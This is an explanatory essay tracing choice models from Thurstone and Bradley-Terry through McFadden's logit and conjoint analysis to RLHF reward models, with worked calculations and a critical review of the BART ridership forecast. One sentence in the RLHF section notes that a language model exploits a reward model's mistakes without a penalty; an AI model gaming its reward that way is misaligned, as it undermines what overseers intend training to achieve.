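# Choice modelling in marketing, econometrics and psychometrics as a precedent for preference learning

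## What are choice models, and why are they cited in defence of preference learning?

A choice model is a statistical model that gives the probability that a person picks each option from a set. The options might be car, bus and train, or two brands of toothpaste, or two answers from a chatbot. The modeller collects choices, finds the option values that make those choices most probable, and uses these values to predict new choices. Psychologists have fitted such models since the 1920s, and economists and market researchers since about 1970.

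Different people choose differently from the same set of options, and so does the same person on different days. A choice model allows for this by giving each option a probability of being chosen, rather than predicting a single choice.

In preference learning, AI developers now fit the same kind of model to people's comparisons of AI outputs, and train AI systems on the result. Some critics object that human preferences are too inconsistent to learn from. One possible reply is that psychologists, economists and marketers faced the same inconsistency in earlier work, and their models still made useful predictions.

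### Paired-comparison scaling in psychometrics

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, published the founding model in 1927. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that an observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions does not always give the same answer. Thurstone used this variation to measure the distance between the specimens. The more consistently the observer prefers one to the other, the further apart the two are in perceived quality. If the observer gave the same answer every time, the comparisons would show the order of the specimens but not the distances between them. Psychologists call this method paired-comparison scaling. It places items on a numerical scale using repeated judgements of which of two is better or greater.

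The same year, Thurstone applied the idea to crime in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. Each of 266 students received all 171 possible pairs from a list of nineteen offences and underlined the more serious offence in each pair. About 75 per cent thought forgery worse than bootlegging, for example. From these percentages Thurstone placed all nineteen offences on one scale, with vagrancy at the bottom, and then compared the scale with the answers. The scale implied that 83 per cent of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent had. For some other pairs, the implied and actual percentages differed by as much as 8 or 9 points. The comparisons with all the other offences put rape at the top of the scale, although 56 per cent of the students judged homicide worse than rape.

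Thurstone noted that the scale measured seriousness as the students judged it, and that they might be "quite wrong" by some objective standard. He also admitted a weakness in the method, which was that the theory described one observer repeating a judgement many times, while the data came from 266 people who each judged once. The method therefore treated disagreement between people as if it were variation in one person's judgements.

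In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model closely related to Thurstone's. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one item beats another depend only on the difference between their scores.

### Discrete choice models in econometrics

The economist Daniel McFadden brought these ideas into economics, as he recalls in Access Magazine. Around 1970, transport planners relied on "gravity models", which divided a city into zones and estimated the traffic between two zones from their sizes and the travel time between them. These models were little help in predicting what would happen if a bus line moved. McFadden proposed modelling the individual traveller instead, using details such as the walk to the stop, the wait, and whether a car was available.

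Economists had a theory of how much of a good people buy as its price changes, but none for either-or choices, such as car or bus. McFadden drew on Thurstone and on the later theorists Jacob Marschak and Duncan Luce to build what economists now call a discrete choice model. Each option has a value that depends on its attributes, plus a random term, and the traveller takes the option with the highest total. Models with this structure are called random utility models.

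When a city raises its parking charges, some drivers dislike buses so much that they pay, while others who were close to switching now switch. The model estimates the share of each. McFadden attributes the probabilities largely to differences in taste across a population, whereas Thurstone began with fluctuation within one person's mind. Both explanations lead to much the same mathematics, so researchers cannot tell from a fitted model alone which is true. McFadden's team tried the method on a hard case, forecasting the use of a new San Francisco rail system before it opened.

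### Conjoint analysis in marketing

Market researchers had a different problem, which was deciding what features a new product should have. Conjoint analysis is a survey method for inferring how much people value a product's features from how they choose among or rate designed product profiles. Its theoretical starting point was a 1964 paper by Luce and the statistician John Tukey, and Paul Green and Vithala Rao published the first article on it in a marketing journal in 1971. *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis* (Green, Krieger and Wind, 2001) put the number of its applications in the thousands.

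Their worked example is a credit card described by twelve attributes, among them annual price, cash rebate, baggage insurance and airport club admission. Each attribute has between two and six levels, which makes 186,624 possible cards. Nobody could rate them all, so the researchers selected 64 that together covered the levels evenly, and showed each respondent eight. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take out each card. The researchers used these ratings to estimate a part-worth for every level, which is that level's contribution to the value of the whole card. Adding up part-worths gives a value for any possible card, including those no respondent saw, and a simulator turns these values into predicted market shares.

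Early conjoint studies used ratings or rankings. From the 1980s many analysts asked respondents to choose among profiles, which made the method a direct application of McFadden's models. Companies based large decisions on conjoint results. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *It's Not Easy Being Paul Green*, Green and Jerry Wind surveyed travellers for Marriott to find an "optimal" hotel, and their work led to the Courtyard by Marriott chain, which grew from three hotels in 1983 to about 450.

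### Stated and revealed preference

The traditions also differ in the choices they observe. Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, distinguishes revealed preference from stated preference. Revealed preference means values estimated from real choices, such as commuters' trips, while stated preference means values estimated from choices under experimental conditions, such as a conjoint survey.

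Real choices are stronger evidence than survey answers because the chooser bears the consequences, but they are limited to options that are already available, which excludes a railway still under construction. Surveys can cover any option a researcher can describe, but people may answer a hypothetical question differently from how they would act, a gap researchers call hypothetical bias. The two kinds of evidence can support each other, and McFadden reports that well-structured hypothetical questions have since greatly improved forecasts for innovative products.

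Koyejo asks students to decide whether people's judgements of a language model's output are revealed or stated preferences. Stated preference seems the better answer, because the developer sets up the comparison and the person making it usually has no need to act on the text they pick.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system, by trial and error, to earn a high numerical reward. For most of what people want from a chatbot, nobody knows how to write that reward down. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), a person cannot give a paragraph a meaningful score but can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore builds on such comparisons, in three steps.

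1. People compare outputs. They see a prompt and two responses from a language model, and mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Fitting adjusts the network until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.
3. Developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly under the reward model. They normally add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, because without it the language model exploits the reward model's mistakes.

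The reward model in step 2 is a choice model. Rawat identifies its formula as the binary logit, which is McFadden's model with only two options. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) also presents the Bradley-Terry model as a random utility model and notes its use in fine-tuning ChatGPT. The items are now passages of text, and a neural network replaces the table of scores, but the assumption that links scores to choices is the one Bradley and Terry made in 1952. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common way of training reward models is still based on this assumption. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, keeps the assumption but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

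### The objection from inconsistency

Economists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. This is possible only if the preferences rank the options in a consistent order. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no numbers will fit, because A's number would have to be higher than itself.

People do make disorderly choices of this kind. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite extensive psychological research on framing effects (the same choice comes out differently when the wording changes), anchoring and loss aversion. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that two key assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model fail in practice, including the assumption that preferences are never circular. This leads to the objection that if no utility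 function underlies people's choices, a reward model estimates something that does not exist, and it is unclear what a system trained to maximise that estimate is achieving.

### The defence from precedent

The reply from the history of choice modelling is a reconstruction. Different writers supply its parts, and none of those named here sets it out as a single argument:

1. Human choices were always inconsistent, including the choices that psychologists, economists and marketers studied.
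2. Models that treated the inconsistency as noise around stable values still predicted choices usefully.
3. Reward models are the same kind of model.
4. Therefore inconsistency alone does not defeat preference learning.

Koyejo's slides trace choice models from Thurstone through Luce to McFadden and include a note to students that "utility" in these models corresponds to "reward" in reinforcement learning. McFadden combines premises 1 and 2, conceding that people are less consistent than simple economic theory suggests while maintaining that transport forecasts based on that theory will often be approximately right. Paul Christiano, who led early work on RLHF, grants that simple models of human error have been good enough in narrow domains but doubts this will last. Rawat comes close to the conclusion, saying that RLHF can produce useful systems, but adds that the comparisons only partly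 determine the reward behind them.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, but it doesn't specify what kind of inconsistency the modellers faced, and a choice model can absorb some kinds but is distorted by others. If a rater wavers between two equally good answers, the resulting noise averages out over many comparisons. But a rater who regularly favours the more confident answer, right or wrong, adds a bias that more data of the same sort will only reinforce.

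Premise 2 is a claim about a track record, so the evidence that matters most is forecasts that someone later checked against what people did. A model's good fit to the data that produced it, like Thurstone's 83 against 82 per cent, is weaker support.

Premise 3 is true of the basic mathematics, but two practical questions remain. Econometricians and marketers corrected their models when the simple versions failed, so the precedent is weaker if AI developers have adopted the simple versions without the corrections. The people choosing may also be in a different situation. McFadden explains the success of simple forecasts by arguing that people learn rules that keep them from straying far from their own interest. He finds perception less reliable when the alternatives are unfamiliar or some of their attributes are hidden from direct attention. When someone compares two answers to an unfamiliar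 medical question, correctness is the hardest attribute to see, and they may never find out which answer was correct, whereas a commuter who picks the slower route finds out the same morning.

The step to the conclusion needs the most scrutiny, because premise 2 is about prediction and preference learning requires more than that. A model might predict choices well and still be wrong about what people want. Also, a forecaster only uses the model's scores to predict choices, whereas RLHF trains a system to find whatever scores highest. Conjoint analysts also search for the best hotel or credit card, but only among features they listed in advance, and customers can still refuse the product. The effect of strong optimisation on a model of human choice is a separate empirical question, and firms, schools and AI laboratories have all produced evidence on it.

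### The critics' position

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject a "preferentist" approach to AI alignment that includes more than the defence tries to save. They divide it into four claims: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. They accept that the first claim has been "wildly successful" as a working assumption across the social sciences, but argue that adding noise to it does not capture the systematic ways people depart from it.

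They also hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these values cannot all be measured on a single scale. On this view, reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade everything off against everything else, but it is the wrong foundation for a general-purpose assistant. The assistant should instead follow standards that are appropriate to its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed. Much of this argument would hold even if everyone chose with perfect consistency, so a defence that addresses only inconsistency does not answer it.

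## How does a choice model turn inconsistent choices into a scale of value?

A choice model infers the values of options from how often people choose each one over the others. The more often people reverse their choice between two options, the closer together the model places those options on the scale. The models of Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, Luce and McFadden differ mainly in the distribution of the random term added to each option's value.

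### Thurstone's law

Thurstone supposed that when someone looks at a specimen of handwriting, some process in them registers a degree of excellence. He called this the "discriminal process" and declined to say whether it was psychical, neural or chemical. The degree varies between occasions even though the specimen stays the same. Over many occasions the degrees cluster around a most common one, which Thurstone took as the specimen's scale value. He called the spread around it the discriminal dispersion, which is larger for ambiguous specimens.

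When the observer compares two specimens, each produces a momentary value, and the observer prefers the specimen with the higher one. The difference between the momentary values varies too, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on the true gap between the specimens. The first specimen wins whenever the difference is above zero, so its winning percentage is the share of the curve that lies above zero. Thurstone reversed this step. A table of the normal curve converts the winning percentage into x, the number of standard deviations between zero and the centre of the curve, and the gap follows:

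S1 − S2 = x × √(σ1² + σ2² − 2rσ1σ2)

Here S1 and S2 are the scale values of the two specimens, σ1 and σ2 are their dispersions, and r is the correlation between their fluctuations. Thurstone thought r could be positive or negative. It is positive when an observer in a generous mood sees more excellence in both specimens, and negative when a fine specimen makes the other look worse by contrast.

This equation has too many unknowns to be practical. Even if r is the same for every pair, the problem has no solution with fewer than five specimens, which supply ten percentages for nine unknowns. Thurstone therefore set out five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. In Case V, the simplest, all specimens have the same dispersion, their fluctuations are uncorrelated, and the dispersion serves as the unit of measurement:

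S1 − S2 = 1.4142x

1.4142 is the square root of 2, which appears because both specimens fluctuate. If the first specimen wins 70 per cent of the time, x is 0.52 and the gap is 0.74 units. At 80 per cent, the gap is 1.19 units. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal dispersions to be more useful.

Thurstone defined the scale as whatever spacing of the specimens makes the fluctuations in perception normal, rather than claiming to have discovered that they follow a normal curve. He wrote that the scale "is at best an artificial construct". The definition can still fail a test, because the spacing that makes one specimen's fluctuations normal has to do the same for its neighbours. Thurstone reported that a flat distribution would fail badly, and left open whether some other curve might fit better than the normal one. *An Experimental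 Study of Nationality Preferences* later put the law to what he considered a severe test by applying it to people's preferences among nationalities. The ideal data for the law came from one observer judging each pair of weights or grey papers several hundred times.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

In the Bradley-Terry model each item has a score. If A's score is a and B's score is b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

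where exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(a) turns this into a function of the gap alone, logistic(a − b), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, 2 gives 88 and 3 gives 95. Equivalently, the odds that A beats B are exp(a − b), and the logarithm of the odds is simply a − b.

According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently. It differs from Thurstone's Case V only in using the logistic curve instead of the normal one, and the two curves are hard to tell apart in practice. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, Case V implies that A beats C 85.3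 per cent of the time, and Bradley-Terry implies 84.5 per cent.

The second figure comes from multiplying odds. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C equal the odds of A over C, which here gives 7:3 times 7:3, or 49:9. In 1955, Good proposed this rule as a natural requirement, and Hamilton and colleagues show that it leads to the Bradley-Terry formula without any theory of how the chooser decides.

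Another form of the rule is relevant to the objection about circular preferences. For any three items, the circle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" must be exactly as probable as the reverse circle. The model therefore allows circular choices, as long as they arise by chance and neither direction is more likely than the other.

### Luce's choice axiom

Luce's axiom of 1959 covers choices from sets of any size. Suppose people choose coffee 50 per cent of the time, tea 30 per cent and milk 20 per cent. If the milk runs out, the axiom requires coffee and tea to divide the choices in the same proportion as before, so coffee gets 50/80, or 62.5 per cent, and tea gets 37.5 per cent. In general, the probability of choosing an option from a smaller set is its probability in the full set divided by the total probability of the options that remain.

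Luce justified this by imagining a choice in two stages, in which the chooser first makes a shortlist and then picks from it. He argued that for a simple decision, the chance of ending up with coffee should not depend on which shortlist it passed through. He accepted that the intermediate steps probably matter for complex decisions.

If the axiom holds, we can assign each option a positive number so that the probability of choosing it from a set is its number divided by the sum of the numbers in that set. The proof is short because the choice probabilities from the full set can serve as these numbers. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, with exp(a) and exp(b) as the numbers.

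### From Gumbel noise to the logit formula

Luce's axiom restricts observable choice probabilities, while Thurstone's law describes a hidden process. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) explains that Thurstone's process produces Luce's probabilities if the noise follows a double exponential distribution, now usually called a Gumbel distribution, instead of a normal one. The Gumbel curve is lopsided, with its peak at zero, a mean of 0.58 and a variance of 1.65 (Imbens and Wooldridge, 2007).

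The proof, which Yellott credits to Holman and Marley, uses waiting times. On each occasion, an option's total is its value v plus a new Gumbel draw.

1. A Gumbel draw is the same thing as −log Y, where Y is the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment and happens once per unit of time on average. The option's total is therefore v − log Y.
2. The option with the highest total is the one with the smallest value of Y / exp(v). This quantity is also a waiting time, for an event that happens at the rate exp(v). Choosing the highest total is thus like setting an alarm for each option and taking the option whose alarm rings first.
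3. When several independent alarms ring at constant rates, the chance that a particular one rings first is its share of the total rate.

For options 1 to n, with values v1 to vn, this gives the logit formula:

P(option 1) = exp(v1) / (exp(v1) + exp(v2) + … + exp(vn))

McFadden's conditional logit model replaces each v with a weighted sum of attributes. A bus journey might have the value −0.05 × minutes − 0.4 × fare, plus its random term. After estimating the weights from existing journeys, a researcher can use them to calculate the value of a route that nobody has travelled.

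The logit formula was also much easier to compute, requiring one line of arithmetic for any number of options. McFadden (1976) reported in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that computing choice probabilities from normal errors was easy for three options, computationally demanding for four or five, and impractical beyond that.

The Gumbel distribution has a justification besides convenience. Yellott imagines someone choosing one drink from a table that holds a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If the table instead held ten identical servings of each, the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. With Gumbel noise it does, because the best of ten draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by log 10, and the shift is the same for all three drinks. Yellott proves that no other noise distribution in Thurstone's framework guarantees this.

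Choices between two options cannot confirm that the noise is Gumbel, however. Yellott shows that other distributions produce exactly the same probabilities for pairs, and that the Gumbel is unique only when people also choose among three options. The formula doesn't require noisy values either. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe an alternative in which the chooser deliberately randomizes, balancing expected reward against a penalty for departing from a default habit. If the default treats all options alike, the result is again the logit formula. A good fit therefore supports the formula but doesn't establish which psychological process produced the choices, and McFadden remarked that analysts could use, or misuse, the logit model without any theory of choice.

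### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The logit formula has a consequence that Luce's axiom states directly. Divide the probability of option 1 by the probability of option 2:

P(option 1) / P(option 2) = exp(v1) / exp(v2) = exp(v1 − v2)

The denominator is the same for both options, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on which other options are offered. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

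Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a new option takes the same proportion of each existing option's share. If juice joins coffee, tea and milk and attracts 20 per cent of choices, each of the others loses a fifth of its share. Coffee falls from 50 per cent to 40, tea from 30 to 24 and milk from 20 to 16. This makes forecasting easy, because forecasters need to estimate only the new option's value to predict every share. But the forecasts are wrong when the new option closely resembles an existing one, as in the standard example of a blue bus that competes with a red one.

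A data set that contains only pairs cannot directly test IIA, because no two options ever appear together in sets of different sizes. It can test only the rule about multiplying odds.

### Fitting the scores

Suppose people compare three items, A, B and C, 100 times per pair. A beats B 70 times, B beats C 70 times and A beats C 80 times. No set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces all three results. A win rate of 70 per cent corresponds to a score gap of log(70/30), or 0.85, so the first two results put A 1.69 above C. The third result puts A only log(80/20), or 1.39, above C.

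Maximum likelihood estimation handles inconsistent choices by finding the scores that make the observed results most probable. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) gives the log-likelihood as the sum, over all comparisons, of the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each result. This sum is always negative, and scores that bring it closer to zero fit the observed results better.

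Only gaps affect the probabilities, so B's score can be set to 0. A did as well against B as B did against C, so the best-fitting scores put A and C at equal distances d above and below B. The log-likelihood is then

140 log P(d) + 60 log(1 − P(d)) + 80 log P(2d) + 20 log(1 − P(2d))

where P(d) stands for logistic(d). The table shows its value for four choices of d.

| d | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Log-likelihood |
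|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | −207.9 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 73% | −176.1 |
| 0.76 | 68% | 68% | 82% | −172.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 88% | −175.3 |

The maximum is at d = 0.76, so the fitted scores are 0.76 for A, 0 for B and −0.76 for C. The fitted win rates differ from the observed ones by about 2 percentage points each. With only 100 comparisons per pair, chance commonly moves a rate by 4 or 5 points, so the differences are no reason to reject the model.

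At the maximum, every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A won 150 of its 200 comparisons, and the fitted rates of 68 and 82 per cent also give 150 expected wins. Zermelo's method finds the scores by starting with all items equal and repeatedly adjusting each item's score to bring its expected wins closer to its actual wins. Here the first round gives scores of 0.50, 0.10 and −0.60, and the second gives 0.64, 0.07 and −0.71. McFadden showed that for logit models the log-likelihood is strictly concave, meaning that it has a single peak, so a search that keeps increasing it cannot get stuck on a lower one.

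When the number of comparisons per pair is fixed, the scores depend only on each item's total wins. Suppose instead that A had beaten B 80 times, B had beaten C 80 times and A had beaten C only 70 times. The totals would still be 150, 100 and 50, and the scores would still be 0.76, 0 and −0.76. But each fitted rate would now differ from the observed rate by about 12 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Because the scores are the same in both cases, an analyst has to compare fitted and observed rates to find out whether a single scale describes the choices.

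### Why inconsistency helps

If the choices are perfectly consistent, with A beating B, B beating C and A beating C every time, the log-likelihood keeps rising as the gaps between the items' scores widen, without ever reaching a maximum. A gap of 5 between neighbouring items makes these results very probable, and a gap of 10 makes them more probable still. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) notes that the maximum-likelihood score of an item that has won and never lost is infinite.

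In 1957, Ford stated the general condition for finite scores. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten some item in the other. *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) points out that the likelihood has no maximum if the comparisons fail this condition.

Utility theory has the same limit. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, if a utility function explains a person's consistent choices, so does any increasing transformation of it. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 predict the same choices as utilities of 1,000, 2 and 1. A choice model can estimate the distances between utilities only from the occasions when a person chooses the option they usually reject, so it needs some inconsistent choices.

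Win frequencies near 0 or 100% are less informative than those near the middle. If A wins 99 times out of 100, the estimated gap is 4.6, and if it wins 98 times the gap is 3.9, so a single judgement changes the estimate by 0.7. The change between 54 and 55 wins is only 0.04. Thurstone therefore gave less weight to percentages near 0 or 100.

These distances are inferred from how often people's choices disagree, though, and that depends on more than how close the options are in value. If people are offered two identical hotel rooms, one at $100 and the other at $99, nearly everyone takes the cheaper one. The Bradley-Terry model therefore puts a wide gap between the rooms, although they differ in value by only a dollar. Thurstone's full law can keep the gap small. Because the rooms are otherwise identical, their perceived values rise and fall together, so r is close to 1 and the square root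 that multiplies x is close to zero. Case V and Bradley-Terry drop that term and treat every pair as equally easy to compare.

### What choices cannot reveal

Even with plenty of inconsistency, choices leave two properties of the scale undetermined. One is the zero point. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the gaps between scores, so it doesn't change the choice probabilities. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mean an item is worthless, and the model will put some items above zero even if all of them are bad. Thurstone called the origin of his scale arbitrary and assigned zero to one of the specimens.

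The other is the size of the values apart from the size of the noise. Let the Gumbel noise have a scale parameter μ, where a larger μ means less noise. *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives its variance as π²/(6μ²). The choice probability then becomes

P(A beats B) = logistic(μ × (a − b))

The choice probability depends only on the product of μ and the gap in value, so choice data cannot separate the two. Suppose one person sees a gap of 2 between two products and judges with μ = 1, while another sees a gap of 1 but judges twice as precisely, with μ = 2. Both pick the better product 88 per cent of the time. More data would not help, because the two people would have the same probabilities for every choice. The usual solution is to set the noise to a standard size, which makes it possible to estimate the gaps but does not show which person cares more.

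Yellott proves the corresponding result for Case V, where the mean, variance and common correlation of the noise all drop out. This also resolves one of Thurstone's worries, because a generous mood that raises the value of every option by the same amount on a given day does not affect which option is chosen.

The confounding matters when comparing scores from different groups. If tired respondents answer more randomly than rested ones, their estimated values all shrink towards each other, and they appear to care less about everything. Koyejo therefore warns that scores need to be normalised before anyone compares them across data sets. Ratios of weights within a single model are safer, because μ multiplies both weights and cancels. For example, if travellers' estimated weights are −0.05 per minute and −0.4 per dollar, saving a minute is worth 12.5 cents to them.

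### Part-worths in conjoint analysis

Giving each item its own score is impractical when the items are all possible versions of a product. Conjoint analysis estimates part-worths instead, and the credit card with twelve attributes needs no more than 72 of them.

A hotel room with two features illustrates the method. The room costs $100 or $150 a night, with or without breakfast. Only differences between part-worths matter, so we can set the part-worths of the $150 price and of no breakfast to zero. That leaves two part-worths, p for the $100 price and q for breakfast.

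- Offered a $100 room and a $150 room, both without breakfast, 77 per cent of respondents choose the cheaper one. The log-odds are log(77/23), so p = 1.2.
- Offered two $150 rooms, one with breakfast, 69 per cent choose the one with breakfast. The log-odds are log(69/31), so q = 0.8.

The model now gives each of the four possible rooms a value and can predict how people will choose between any two of them. A $100 room without breakfast is worth 1.2 and a $150 room with breakfast is worth 0.8, so the model predicts that 60 per cent of people will choose the cheaper room, although nobody has yet faced that choice. Breakfast is worth two-thirds as much as a $50 saving, or about $33 if each dollar counts equally. In a real study, respondents face many more pairs or larger sets, and the analyst estimates all the part-worths together by maximum likelihood, as with A, B and C.

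The prediction depends on the sum being correct. If guests who pay $150 expect breakfast and resent not getting it, breakfast is worth more in the expensive room than in the cheap one, and no pair of values for p and q can capture this. The analyst can add a third number for the combination, but must first think to include it.

McFadden pointed out in 1976 that a weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks. Its terms can be complicated functions of the attributes, and with enough suitable terms it can approximate any smooth function. A neural network also approximates complicated functions, but it learns the terms from data, so nobody has to list them.

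### The reward model's loss function

The reward model in RLHF takes this last step. Zeng and colleagues translate between the two fields by treating the prompt as the situation in which someone chooses and the possible responses as the options. They start from a random utility model, assume Gumbel noise and arrive at the logit formula for two responses. The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood and the quantity that developers minimise, called the loss, look like this:

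Bradley-Terry log-likelihood = sum over comparisons of log logistic(winner's score − loser's score)

Reward-model loss = −(average over comparisons of log logistic(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)))

Here r(x, y) is the network's score for response y to prompt x. The loss has a minus sign because developers minimise it, and it is an average instead of a sum. Neither change affects which scores are best, so minimising the loss maximises the Bradley-Terry likelihood. If the network could give A, B and C any scores, training it on the 300 comparisons above would produce gaps of 0.76, and the loss would fall from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.575.

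Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a new deadline, and the other tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A rater prefers the first. If the network scores the polite response 1 point higher, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 73 per cent, and the loss is 0.31. Training then widens the gap between the scores, with a gradient of size 0.27, which is the probability the network gave to the rejected response. If the network scores the rude response 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient has size 0.73.

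Because the reward model uses the same formula, it has the same limitations. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt doesn't change the loss, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. So if a poem written for one prompt scores 3 and a tax calculation for another scores 1, that isn't evidence that the poem is the better response. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward is unique only if the score of some reference response is known.

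The noise scale also affects how far training moves the system. Raters who answer more randomly produce a reward model with smaller gaps between the scores of different responses. The penalty for moving away from the original language model does not shrink with those gaps, so careless raters leave the system closer to where it started than careful raters with the same values would.

RLHF differs from Thurstone's work more in its data than in its formula. Thurstone's students all judged the same pairs of offences, so each pair had its own percentage. In RLHF a response may appear in only one comparison, and if it wins, a separate score for it would be infinite. Estimates stay finite only because the network cannot set each score independently. It has to score responses by features they share, such as politeness, so a polite reply that loses to a rude one plays the same role as a reversal in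 repeated judgements of one of Thurstone's pairs. Distances on the reward scale therefore depend on which responses the network treats as similar, as well as on what the raters chose. The log-likelihood is also no longer guaranteed to have a single peak, because it is concave in the scores but not in the network's weights.

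## How well have choice models predicted what people do?

We also need a baseline to judge a forecast against what people later did. If 76 per cent of people did the same thing, guessing that answer every time would be slightly more accurate than a model that is right about 75 per cent of them.

### The BART forecast

The most famous success in choice modelling is a forecast of how many commuters would use Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), the new San Francisco railway. McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972, surveyed a larger group in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden, 2002) reports that the team predicted BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips, and that it carried 6.2 per cent. The official forecast was about 15 per cent, which McFadden attributes to a loose use of gravity models and "a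 dollop of BART boosterism".

McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses. An earlier Berkeley paper, Kenneth Train's *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (1977), gives the figures behind this concession, which make the success look much smaller.

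Train fitted a logit model to data on 771 workers who, before BART opened, drove alone, shared a car, or took a bus they reached on foot or by car. To forecast BART use, he added the options of reaching BART on foot, by bus or by car. Relying on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), he calculated a value for each new option, largely from its cost, travel time and waiting time. He assumed that walking to BART was like walking to a bus in everything the model left out, such as comfort and the risk of crime. He then predicted the share choosing each option among workers interviewed after the opening.

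The table compares these shares with the workers' actual choices, in per cent. The last two columns leave out the option of walking to BART.

| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual | Forecast, no walking to BART | Actual, no walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Sharing a car | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 | – | – |
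| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The full forecast gave BART 12.3 per cent of work trips, but the actual share was 6.8 per cent. The error came from walking to the station, an option whose share the model overestimated twelvefold. After seeing this, Train removed the option and the four workers who had chosen it, then recalculated. The new forecast was 6.3 per cent, against an actual share of 6.2 per cent, and all eight percentages in McFadden's article match this second version. So the famous forecast excludes people who walk to BART, and Train knew to exclude them only because he had the 1975 data.

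Even the second version's accuracy was partly luck. Train's percentages imply a sample of 635 workers, of whom 43 used BART. With so few riders, chance alone would commonly move the observed share by a percentage point, so a perfect model would usually have missed by more than 0.1 points. Train also applied the model to the actual workers of 1975 and a simulation of that year's transport system, which gave him information that a planner in 1972 would have lacked.

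The uncorrected forecast was too high by a factor of 1.8, only slightly better than BART's official forecast. According to Melvin Webber's comment in ACCESS Magazine, BART had expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400, so its forecast was too high by a factor of 2.0.

A second baseline is to assume that the railway would not change the shares of workers driving alone, sharing a car and using public transport. Among the 771 workers interviewed before the opening, these shares were 56, 23 and 21 per cent. Afterwards they were 60, 22 and 19 per cent, whereas the model had forecast 53, 21 and 26. If the two samples were comparable, assuming no change would have been more accurate overall than the model. But planners needed to know how many passengers would take BART rather than the bus, which this baseline could not predict.

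Train looked for the causes of the errors. IIA was at most a minor one. It makes a new form of public transport draw too many people from cars, but two models without IIA still overpredicted use of public transport by 35 and 22 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the logit model. Train found better evidence that something he had not measured put people off walking to BART. A model fitted to the 1975 choices gave this option a significantly lower value than its measured attributes could explain. He tested whether people disliked walking to a station more than walking to a bus stop, perhaps because car parks surrounded many stations, but found no significant difference.

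Incorrect walking times probably caused the bus error. The 1975 times came from a simulation of the bus network that planners expected to have in 1980. The researchers removed the bus lines that did not exist yet but forgot to lengthen the walks, so buses looked easier to reach than they were. Train called these conclusions tentative and planned to repeat the tests with walking times calculated by hand.

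### Hypothetical bias

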